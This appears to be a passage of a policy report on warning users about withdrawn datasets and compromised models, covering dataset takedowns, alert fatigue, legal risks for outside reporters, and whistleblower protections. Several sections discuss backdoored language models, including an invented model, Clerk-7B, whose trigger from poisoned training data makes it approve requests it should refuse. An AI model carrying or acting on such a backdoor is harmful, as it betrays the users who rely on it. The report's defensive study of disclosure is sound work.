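Researchers kept using two face and person recognition datasets long after their creators had withdrawn them. One of them, DukeMTMC, consisted of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, and its creators took it down in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. In the blog post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported that at least 135 later papers used the data. At least 116 of them, or 86%, used derived datasets, which reuse the original's data in modified form. One of the most popular, DukeMTMC-ReID, was still free to download.

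In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) extended this work to 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M or a third face dataset. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and its derivatives in 2020, and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives. If the sample is representative, this suggests roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. The true totals may be higher, since they could not find every derivative and did not cover use outside published research.

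These figures are better evidence about silent removal than about how people respond to an explicit warning, because the creators never clearly gave one. After the withdrawal, DukeMTMC's web page returned an error. One of the dataset's creators apologised, but not through its official channels. The page for MS-Celeb-1M contained only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over". Some of the 2020 papers may also describe experiments finished before the withdrawal.

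Recipients may be more likely to act on a withdrawal when the reason for it puts them at risk themselves. A dataset that violates other people's privacy still works for the researcher using it, whereas a poisoned one could damage the researcher's own model. Even then, recipients have to know that their copy came from the withdrawn dataset.

Information about a dataset often disappears when someone builds on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset licensed only for non-commercial research, but just three stated that restriction. A security warning on the original dataset's page could get lost in the same way.

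Machine learning has no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, cite a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came with no explanation. They recommend that dataset sites keep a permanent page with the reason for withdrawal and instructions for people who still have the data. The site Papers with Code kept such a page for Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures withdrawn over offensive content, and stated there that nobody should use the dataset.

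Peng and colleagues also propose that conferences ask authors to name the datasets they used and check whether any had been withdrawn. This could reach researchers who never revisit a dataset's page. It would work for derived datasets only if reviewers had a list of them, and it would not affect companies that don't publish their work.

### False alarms

People who receive too many irrelevant alerts may start ignoring all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The website experiments can't show how quickly this happens, because they lasted only a few weeks and each owner received at most three rounds of emails. Alert fatigue would be a greater concern for a system that sends warnings about models for years.

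Lineage searches could create many false alarms. In the earlier example of searching a whole hub, emailing the owner of every flagged model would produce about 32 false alarms for each correct warning. Narrowing the search first would reduce that to about one for every three correct warnings.

Scanner results can cause the same problem. For example, automatic warnings about Hugging Face's own test model would have gone to 350 repositories for little reason. The sender should check what the file does before contacting anyone, and should reserve urgent messages for confirmed compromises. If a model is only exposed, its owner could get a calmer message asking them to run a test. Both messages should show exactly where the model's name appears in the recipient's code, so the recipient can quickly check whether the warning is correct.

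### How the losses multiply

The number of people who act on a warning depends on how many the sender can trace, how many of those receive it, how many recipients believe it, and how many believers do what it says. If N people use a compromised model, the number who act is

N × traced × reached × believed × acted

where each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous step. The rates below are invented, for a model with 10,000 users.

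| Step | Invented rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Traced | 20% | 2,000 |
| Reached | 60% | 1,200 |
| Believed | 50% | 600 |
| Acted | 70% | 420 |

None of these rates is especially bad, but together they mean that only 420 of the 10,000 users (4.2%) act. Raising the share who believe the message from 50% to 75% would increase that number to 630, and persuading everyone who believes it to act would increase it to only 600. Doubling the share traced, from 20% to 40%, would increase it to 840. If the sender can trace only 2,000 users, even a perfect message will leave the other 8,000 unwarned.

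The formula can also underestimate a warning's effect, because people sometimes skip a step. In the 2017 experiment, some owners with exposed source code received a tracked email. Only 6% of them visibly opened it, viewed the full report and then fixed the problem, yet the group's repair rate was 11 percentage points higher than the control group's. Some owners probably learned enough from the email to fix the problem without the report, and others may have read the email without loading the tracking image.

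A single recipient can also protect many others, as when the repair to the shared script protected nine websites. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 users get the compromised model through one software library. If the library's maintainer replaces that model with a clean one, and half of those users install the new version within a month, 1,500 people stop using the compromised model. That is more than three times the 420 who acted on individual warnings, and most of the 1,500 may never have read the advisory.

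## What legal risks does an outside reporter run?

In 2025, Google suspended developer Mark Russo's account because he had uploaded a public research dataset that turned out to contain sexual images of children. He reported the dataset after the suspension, and his report led to its removal. Readers could easily get the order wrong from the headline of 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, which adds that Google "Banned Him For It" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

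### The NudeNet case

The dataset, NudeNet, holds more than 700,000 images collected from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered it since June 2019. Developers use it to train software that detects nudity. Russo was building a nudity-detection app and wanted to test it on NudeNet, so he unzipped the dataset into his Google Drive.

Google suspended his account shortly afterwards. On 31 July, according to 404 Media, he lost 14 years of email and the Google services that ran his apps and sold advertising in them. He appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google upheld the suspension and rejected a second appeal.

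Russo also contacted the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The Canadian centre checked the dataset with image-matching software and by hand. Its report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. The centre sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which took the dataset down.

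Google restored Russo's account months after suspending it, and only after 404 Media asked about it. A spokesperson said Google's review should have found that the upload was not malicious.

A poster on Hacker News who claims to be Russo says that NudeNet stayed online for two months after Google flagged his files. The forum does not verify identities, and the poster's claim to have uploaded nothing contradicts 404 Media's account. If NudeNet did stay online that long, other people could download the images for two months after Google had detected them in one user's account.

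The Canadian centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used software trained on it. It reviewed 50 and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the software. If those 50 were typical, about 65 research groups would have held the images. Neither the centre nor 404 Media mentions contacting the researchers, who would have been unusually easy to warn because academic papers normally give an email address.

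404 Media reports no criminal charge or lawsuit against Russo, but other reporters could face one, depending on what they do.

| What the reporter does | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Downloads a public model and tests it on their own machine | Usually low |
| Logs in to a server with a password found in a malicious file | Prosecution for computer misuse |
| Decrypts a model hidden inside an app | A claim for bypassing a digital lock |
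| Probes an online service in ways its terms forbid | An account ban or a contract claim |
| Publishes a company's internal training log | A trade-secret or confidentiality claim |
| Names a company as the author of a backdoor | A defamation claim |
| Keeps or shares suspected abuse images | Prosecution for possession or distribution |

### Access to other people's computers

Computer-misuse laws mainly prohibit accessing a system without permission. A reporter who takes apart a malicious model may find the address and password of the server that collects the stolen data. Reading these details is usually lawful, but using them to log in usually isn't, even if the server belongs to a criminal and holds a list of victims the reporter wants to warn.

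The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* also lists extortionate threats based on information from unauthorized access, so an intruder who demands money to stay silent could commit a second offence. The computer's owner can sue under the Act if its losses, including the cost of investigating the intrusion, reach $5,000.

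In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that one has no permission, even without intending harm. The Act has no defence for security research, though in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one. The Act also makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that someone will probably use it to commit a computer crime. It is unsettled whether publishing a backdoor's trigger could count.

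A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise breaking through a security measure to enter a system without permission, at least in cases that are not minor. National courts decide what counts as a security measure. One German programmer found an unencrypted database password inside a company's software, used it, and discovered he could see the data of several hundred thousand customers. He reported the problem, and in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000. The justice ministry proposed an exemption for security research that November, but the governing coalition collapsed a few days later.

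### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A model that anyone can download from a hub normally has no such measure. But a reporter risks violating Section 1201 by, for example, decrypting an app's files to check whether the app contains a compromised model.

Every three years, the government considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. In the last round, researchers asked for one to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased or sexually explicit outputs. They said section 1201 stopped them from getting around safeguards such as account controls. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies'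 control over their own platforms, which an exemption from copyright law would not change. One of its officials told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The law on prompts is still unsettled. The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption. It thought that section 1201 did not apply to most of what the researchers wanted to do, but that certain prompts could count as bypassing a lock. A reporter who tries unusual inputs on a commercial service to find a backdoor therefore can't be sure this is legal.

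The same ruling renewed an older exemption for good-faith security research on computer programs. To qualify, the researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner. The exemption would probably cover someone who decrypts an app on their own phone to look for a backdoor. But courts have not settled whether a model's weights are a computer program, or whether copyright protects them. The exemption lasts three years, and the Copyright Office has opened the next round in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

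EU and British law also prohibit bypassing digital locks. Both allow some cryptography research and let a lawful user of a program study and test how it works. Neither has a general exemption for AI research, and the status of model weights is just as uncertain.

### Terms of service and confidentiality

Someone who tests an online service is more likely to have their account banned than to be sued. Companies can ban a user within minutes, without first proving anything in court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

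A ban from a model hub could also hinder the warning, since the reporter would lose the account they need to open discussions and contact the owners of derived models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to give users reasons for a suspension and hear their complaints, with a human involved in the decision. A hub that shares files with the public probably counts as an online platform, but private cloud storage such as Russo's is probably outside the complaint rules.

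People who have promised confidentiality face a greater risk of a lawsuit. A tester who signed a non-disclosure agreement may have agreed not to publish anything, and the company could ask a court to stop the publication or award damages. A reporting form can also come with conditions. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell third parties or the public about a flaw without notice from the company. This rule is reasonable for a flaw the company can fix, but it could delay a warning to customers if the company is slow. A reporter should therefore read the terms before submitting anything.

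### Trade secrets

Someone who discovers a trigger by testing a public model has usually not taken a trade secret. American law permits reverse engineering, and EU and British law permit people to study and test a product they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to. But if an insider sends the reporter a training log or an unpublished list of datasets, a company could claim that the reporter published information they knew someone had leaked.

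In the United States, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this exception does not cover posting the secret online. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has an exception for revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and English courts recognise a public-interest defence to breach of confidence. Neither is certain to cover a backdoor that the company introduced by accident, because the company may have done nothing illegal. A reporter with a leaked log can often reduce the risk by using the log to find the problem, reproducing the problem on the public model, and publishing only the test.

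### If the accusation is wrong

A developer whom a reporter wrongly accuses might sue for defamation or, if customers leave, for interference with its business.

The wording of a warning can affect the reporter's legal risk, as a case between two security companies shows. Malwarebytes' software had labelled programs from a competitor, Enigma Software, as "malicious" and as "threats". In 2023 a US appeals court held that, in this context, those words were claims that could be proved true or false, while "potentially unwanted program" was an opinion. It allowed Enigma to pursue claims of false advertising and interference with its business. A university researcher who sells nothing would be much less exposed to a false-advertising claim, but security companies publish many of the warnings about models and often compete with one another.

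American defamation law protects reporters fairly well. When the subject is of public concern, the company generally has to prove that the statement was false. A well-known company usually also has to prove that the reporter knew it was false or seriously doubted it. A small, unknown publisher of a model or dataset may only have to prove that the reporter was careless.

In England and Wales, a company suing for defamation must first show serious financial loss. The reporter then has to prove either that the accusation is true or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A reporter who tested the model carefully and asked the publisher for an explanation would have a better chance with the public interest defence than one who reposted a scanner's result.

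Defamation law in the EU varies between countries. A 2024 directive gives some protection against abusive lawsuits over public participation, including early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims. It applies to civil cases with a cross-border element, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law. It would not stop a well-founded claim by a wrongly accused developer.

### Possession of illegal images

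Two sources describe criminal liability for possessing child sexual abuse images too broadly. Maiberg (2025), in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, reports that most people who downloaded NudeNet probably didn't know it contained them, but describes their possession of the images as technically criminal. Longpre and colleagues likewise treat such material as a matter of strict liability, meaning a person can be guilty without guilty intent.

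US federal law punishes people who knowingly possess the images, so someone who downloaded NudeNet without knowing it contained them should have a good defence, but the risk increases once they find out. Federal law also provides a defence for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. That defence would not have helped a NudeNet user who knew about the images and kept the full dataset.

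English law has a defence for people who had not seen an image and had no reason to suspect that it was indecent, and another for people with a legitimate reason to possess it. A researcher should be very cautious about relying on the second, because courts decide case by case what is legitimate. They also treat deliberately downloading or copying such an image as "making" it, a more serious offence. EU law requires member states to punish intentional possession "without right", but allows them to make exceptions for scientific and similar purposes, so a researcher's legal position depends on the country.

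A researcher with a good defence can still be investigated. When Google detects abuse material, it reports the material to NCMEC or another authority and may include information that identifies the user. NCMEC forwards reports to police forces around the world. A researcher who lets a folder synchronise to the cloud could therefore become a suspect before knowing that the images exist.

Recent proposals on testing would help specialists more than people like Russo. In November 2025 the British government put forward an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models produce abuse images. It would not help an independent developer who finds real images in a dataset but has no authorisation. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would give AI developers who screen their training data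 for known abuse material limited protection from liability. It is aimed at companies that search their own collections.

### What the Justice Department has promised

The Department of Justice's policy on Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases, updated in May 2022, directs federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer.

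The policy also rules out CFAA charges for merely breaking a public website's terms of service. For example, someone who uses a pseudonym on a site that forbids them has broken a contract but should not face a federal hacking charge. But if the company clearly withdraws permission, such as in a cease-and-desist letter that the reporter has received and understood, prosecutors will treat any further access as unauthorized. At that point, the reporter should stop testing and get legal advice.

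A backdoor that makes an email assistant approve fraudulent payments is clearly a security flaw, but biased or offensive answers may not be. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, had asked the department how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

When it announced the policy, the Department of Justice said that calling something research would not be a "free pass" for people acting in bad faith. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA. A future administration could also withdraw the policy.

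### Safe harbors from companies

A company can promise not to sue people who test its systems, but many of these promises were written for ordinary software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that company disclosure policies generally don't cover AI flaws unrelated to security.

HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January to fill this gap. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI testing and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. Research done for extortion is not protected. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection because of a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to common research practice.

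New HackerOne programmes include its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version does not add any systems to the list that the company has opened for testing, so a reporter should check both the safe harbor and the list. IBM's own policy (IBM, 2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public. A company with similar wording might argue that an early public warning had harmed it.

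A safe harbor binds only those who have agreed to it. Suppose a model hub promises not to sue a reporter who exposes a malicious model. The model's publisher can still sue for defamation, and a cloud company can still suspend the reporter's account, as Google did with Russo. The promise can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a criminal case, but it may help the reporter in one because it is evidence that the hub permitted the access.

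GitHub partly deals with this in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. It shares a reporter's name with an affected third party only if the reporter agrees in writing. It may pass on the substance of a report without the name, but only after telling the reporter and getting a commitment from the third party not to sue the reporter. A model hub could ask for the same commitment before it forwards a report to a publisher. Waiting for the commitment would delay the report, so the hub should suspend a dangerous file in the meantime.

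| Protection | Whom it binds | Who can still act against the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | US federal prosecutors | State prosecutors, foreign authorities, companies |
| US security-research exemption | Anyone suing or prosecuting under the ban on bypassing access controls | Anyone with a claim under another law |
| Company safe harbor | The company that adopts it | Prosecutors and every other company |
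| British authorisation to test for abuse images | British prosecutors, within the terms of the authorisation | Foreign authorities |

### The objection to broad immunity

If nobody could sue a reporter, people could publish accusations without checking them, and a competitor could describe an attack on a rival as research. An innocent developer might lose most of its users because of a scanner's false alarm and have no way to recover the loss. Opponents of the 2024 copyright exemption similarly argued that its proposed wording was too broad and could damage software markets and even cover Blu-ray players.

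Legal protections for reporters usually come with conditions. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who report security flaws if they do not intend harm, do no more than they need to prove the flaw, promptly tell the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and do not publish without the centre's consent. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. Its conditions include reporting the flaw immediately and, within ten days of the repair, deleting any data obtained.

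These conditions work better for reporting a flaw in an honest company's server than for reporting a malicious model, whose owner may be the attacker. But someone who downloads a public model and tests it on their own machine has probably not accessed anyone else's system, so they may not need this kind of exemption. Their main legal risk is being sued over what they publish.

Legal protection should have different limits for testing and for accusations. Careful testing rarely harms anyone, so it can have broad protection. A private report to a hub or coordinator deserves strong protection because the recipient can check it before acting. The reporter should lose that protection only if they knew the report was false or didn't care whether it was true. American and English defamation law already give some private reports a similar privilege when the recipient has a proper interest in the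 information. A public accusation can do much more damage, so it seems fair to expect the reporter to have checked it and to correct mistakes quickly.

### How to lower the risk

A reporter can avoid many of these problems by testing public files on a machine they own and stopping once they have enough evidence. If a malicious file contains someone's password, the reporter should pass the details to the hub or the police without trying it. They should never ask for money in return for silence. A dated record of each test, with the commands and results, will help show that they acted in good faith.

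Recording a file's name, revision and hash is usually better than keeping or circulating copies, especially for stolen personal data and confidential documents, where each copy can create a new legal problem. A malicious model is a partial exception, because the attacker may delete it before anyone else can examine it. The reporter can ask the hub to preserve the file, or keep one copy on an isolated machine and give the hub its hash.

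The warning should describe what the reporter found and avoid guessing who was responsible or why they did it. For the invented model Clerk-7B, a reporter might write: "With the trigger, revision 4 approved 97 of 100 requests that it should have refused. Without the trigger, it approved two." Anyone with the trigger can check this. Writing "ExampleLab planted a backdoor to defraud its customers" would add claims about who planted the backdoor and why, which testing the model can't establish. If the only evidence is a scanner's flag, the reporter should call the model "flagged" and name the scanner.

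It also helps to have a second person reproduce the result and a lawyer read the draft. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation advises security researchers, and the Security Research Legal Defense Fund can help pay for a lawyer. If a threatening letter arrives, the reporter should keep it and get advice before replying or testing further.

A reporter who finds suspected abuse images should report them directly to the police or a designated body and show the files to no one else, including a hub's security team. They should also disconnect any cloud backup and ask whoever takes the report what to do with the files. The report can give the dataset's name, version and web address, along with a file name or hash if it is already on the screen or in a public listing. Anyone who needs to inspect a large set of unknown images should first look for a version that a child-protection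 body has checked, and should keep the work separate from the account they use for email and business.

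## How can employees and anonymous sources be protected?

Employees often know things about a model that no outside test can show, such as which datasets went into it and who decided to keep quiet about a problem. They also risk more than an outside reporter, because the company they would report pays their salary and can search its records to identify them. Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to a regulator or a manager, and rarely protect an employee who writes directly to customers.

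Suppose an engineer at ExampleLab, the invented publisher of Clerk-7B, knows from a training log that the company trained the released checkpoint on poisoned data. That data created the trigger that makes the model approve requests it should refuse. Managers also know this and have decided not to tell customers. The engineer's protection depends on where they work, whom they tell and what harm the backdoor could do.

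### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains whistleblower rules for AI companies, but they would probably not apply to ExampleLab. They cover "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training a 7-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a research institute on AI law, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. There may be more now, but most companies that publish models on a hub will be far below the threshold.

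An engineer at OpenAI would have a better claim, though still an uncertain one. Under the definitions FindLaw reproduces, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Only these employees can report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety.

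The danger must also be catastrophic, which under SB 53 means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If Clerk-7B's backdoor let criminals steal $50,000 at a time, passing $1 billion would take more than 20,000 thefts, and a court might not treat them as one incident.

The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that this leaves out crimes that a person directs the model to commit. Since an attacker usually has to supply a backdoor's trigger, a company could argue that a person directs every such attack. The engineer could reply that a backdoored model is evading its user's control. Either argument seems plausible, so an engineer deciding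 whether to risk their job can't be sure of being protected.

California's general whistleblower law is more useful for an ordinary backdoor. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a law and reports this to a government agency or a suitable manager. If ExampleLab has told customers that Clerk-7B is free of known security problems, that claim may be illegal deception, and the engineer could report it to the state's Attorney General. The engineer would find it harder to name a law that ExampleLab has broken if the company has said nothing.

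An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask the court for an urgent order against the employer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute that shows why the burden of proof is important. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the discrimination, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

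In a case like this under SB 53, the employee would have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. According to the text on FindLaw, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend an urgent order. The state's own penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI. That maximum is 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a frontier developer "large" under the law.

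### New York, Illinois and other states

New York's general whistleblower law covers current employees, former employees and contractors. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the employer has broken no law. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. A backdoor in software that sorts patients' messages could well qualify. A backdoor that approves fraudulent payments might not, because it threatens people's money rather than their health or safety.

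In an alert, New York Attorney General Letitia James also invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly. An employee who learns that such a company has hidden an incident will then have a specific violation to report.

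Since January 2025, Illinois's whistleblower law has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as well as illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they say that New York is the only exception among states that protect only reports of illegal conduct. One Illinois clause also protects disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure. The clause might cover disclosures to a business customer, but a court could decide that legislators meant it for staffing agencies and their clients.

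### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who work in the same field. It protects them if they reasonably believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists. The AI Act added itself to that list. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date this protection would begin.

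The engineer therefore has to identify a rule that ExampleLab broke. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. Hiding a known backdoor could easily violate that duty, but the Act exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence. If Clerk-7B has such a licence, the engineer may have to rely on a rule in another area the directive covers, such as consumer or data protection.

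The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. However, the AI Act did not protect people who used the channel in its first eight months from retaliation, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned.

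Companies that build on general-purpose models have a separate route. They can complain to the European Commission if they suspect that something is wrong with a model, but they must sign the form and give their contact details.

If an employer punishes someone for a protected report, the directive requires the employer to prove that it had another reason. The employee can also seek temporary relief during the case, as well as full compensation. National laws set the details, so the engineer's position varies by country.

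### Trade secrets

A training log is probably a trade secret, so the engineer could be sued as well as fired. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity under both federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't claim extra damages or legal fees under the federal law from an employee they failed to notify.

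The immunity does not cover disclosures to a customer, a journalist or a private coordinator, and it does not stop a company from firing the engineer. It also does not always end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer's claim proceed against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it was not yet clear that he had taken them solely to report a violation. The engineer would be safer describing the log to a lawyer and asking what to keep before copying anything.

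### The federal bill

A broader bill has been pending in the U.S. Congress since May 2025. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people at AI companies who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to SB 53's because courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

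The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", but the term probably doesn't cover backdoors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it refers to lapses that could let someone steal or hack AI technology or let a foreign entity acquire it. ExampleLab's engineer would have to show a danger to the public or a violation of federal law instead.

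According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the engineer could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. They could get their job back with double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

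When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues say that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to use contracts that prevent protected reports. In other states, an engineer leaving an AI company should have a lawyer read the severance agreement before signing it.

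Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, so someone could well reintroduce it, but it would have to start again.

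Congress could also weaken the state rules. According to one sponsor's office, a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill passes without strong whistleblower provisions, employees in California could lose SB 53's protections.

| Law | Would it cover ExampleLab's engineer? | Does an ordinary backdoor qualify? | Who may receive the report? | Main remedy |
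|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not; the company is too small | Rarely | Attorney General, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Damages, urgent court order, legal fees |
| California's general law | Yes, if an employee | Only if the company broke a law | Government agencies, managers | Damages, urgent court order |
| New York's general law | Yes, including contractors | If it endangers health or safety, or breaks a law | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, lost pay |
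| EU directive | Yes, including contractors | If it involves a breach of listed EU law | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Compensation, temporary relief |
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes | If the engineer suspects a violation of law | Government officials, lawyers | Defence against trade-secret claims only |
| Federal bill (not law) | Yes | If it endangers the public or breaks federal law | Congress, Justice Department, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay |

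### Telling customers directly

Apart from the untested clause in Illinois, none of these American laws clearly protects an email from the engineer to ExampleLab's customers. SB 53 covers reports only to authorities, managers and certain colleagues, although Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes it as protecting employees who "warn the public".

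Even if the engineer follows the law and keeps their job, their report might never lead to a warning, and customers could go on using the backdoored model. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change their behaviour.

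The EU directive protects employees who go public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, usually three months. At 500 downloads a day, Clerk-7B would be downloaded about 45,000 more times during that wait. The directive also protects employees who go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. A private email to 20 affected customers may be less safe for the engineer than a public blog post, because it is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

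Lawmakers could close much of this gap by protecting confidential reports to a technical coordinator, such as CERT/CC, that can test the model and warn its users. Companies would have less reason to object to these reports than to emails sent directly to customers, since someone independent would check the claim first. If the coordinator did nothing for a week, the law could protect a direct warning to customers that contained only what they need to act.

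### Should employees go to the company first?

Employers have good reasons to want to hear about a problem first. The company has the full training records and can fix the model, while an engineer who has seen one log may not know that another team removed the poisoned examples before training. A mistaken report to a regulator could drive away customers, and a careless one could spread knowledge of the trigger.

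Lawyers for employers made similar objections when a California legislator proposed rewards for privacy whistleblowers in February 2026. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) warned that employees could give sensitive information to the government while the company was still working on the problem, or even if they were responsible for it. The company would then risk a lawsuit if it disciplined them, even if the report had no merit.

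These arguments are strong when the company doesn't know about the problem. They are much weaker for ExampleLab's engineer, whose managers already know and have made their decision. Complaining again would mainly show them who disagrees.

California and the EU let employees choose between internal and outside reporting. New York generally expects them to try to notify their employer before going to a public body, but makes exceptions, for example when they reasonably fear that a supervisor would destroy evidence or that the danger is imminent. New York's approach seems sensible for AI too, provided the company has only a short time to respond. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month. A model with 500 downloads a day could be downloaded about 15,000 more times before the first update.

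### How to stay anonymous

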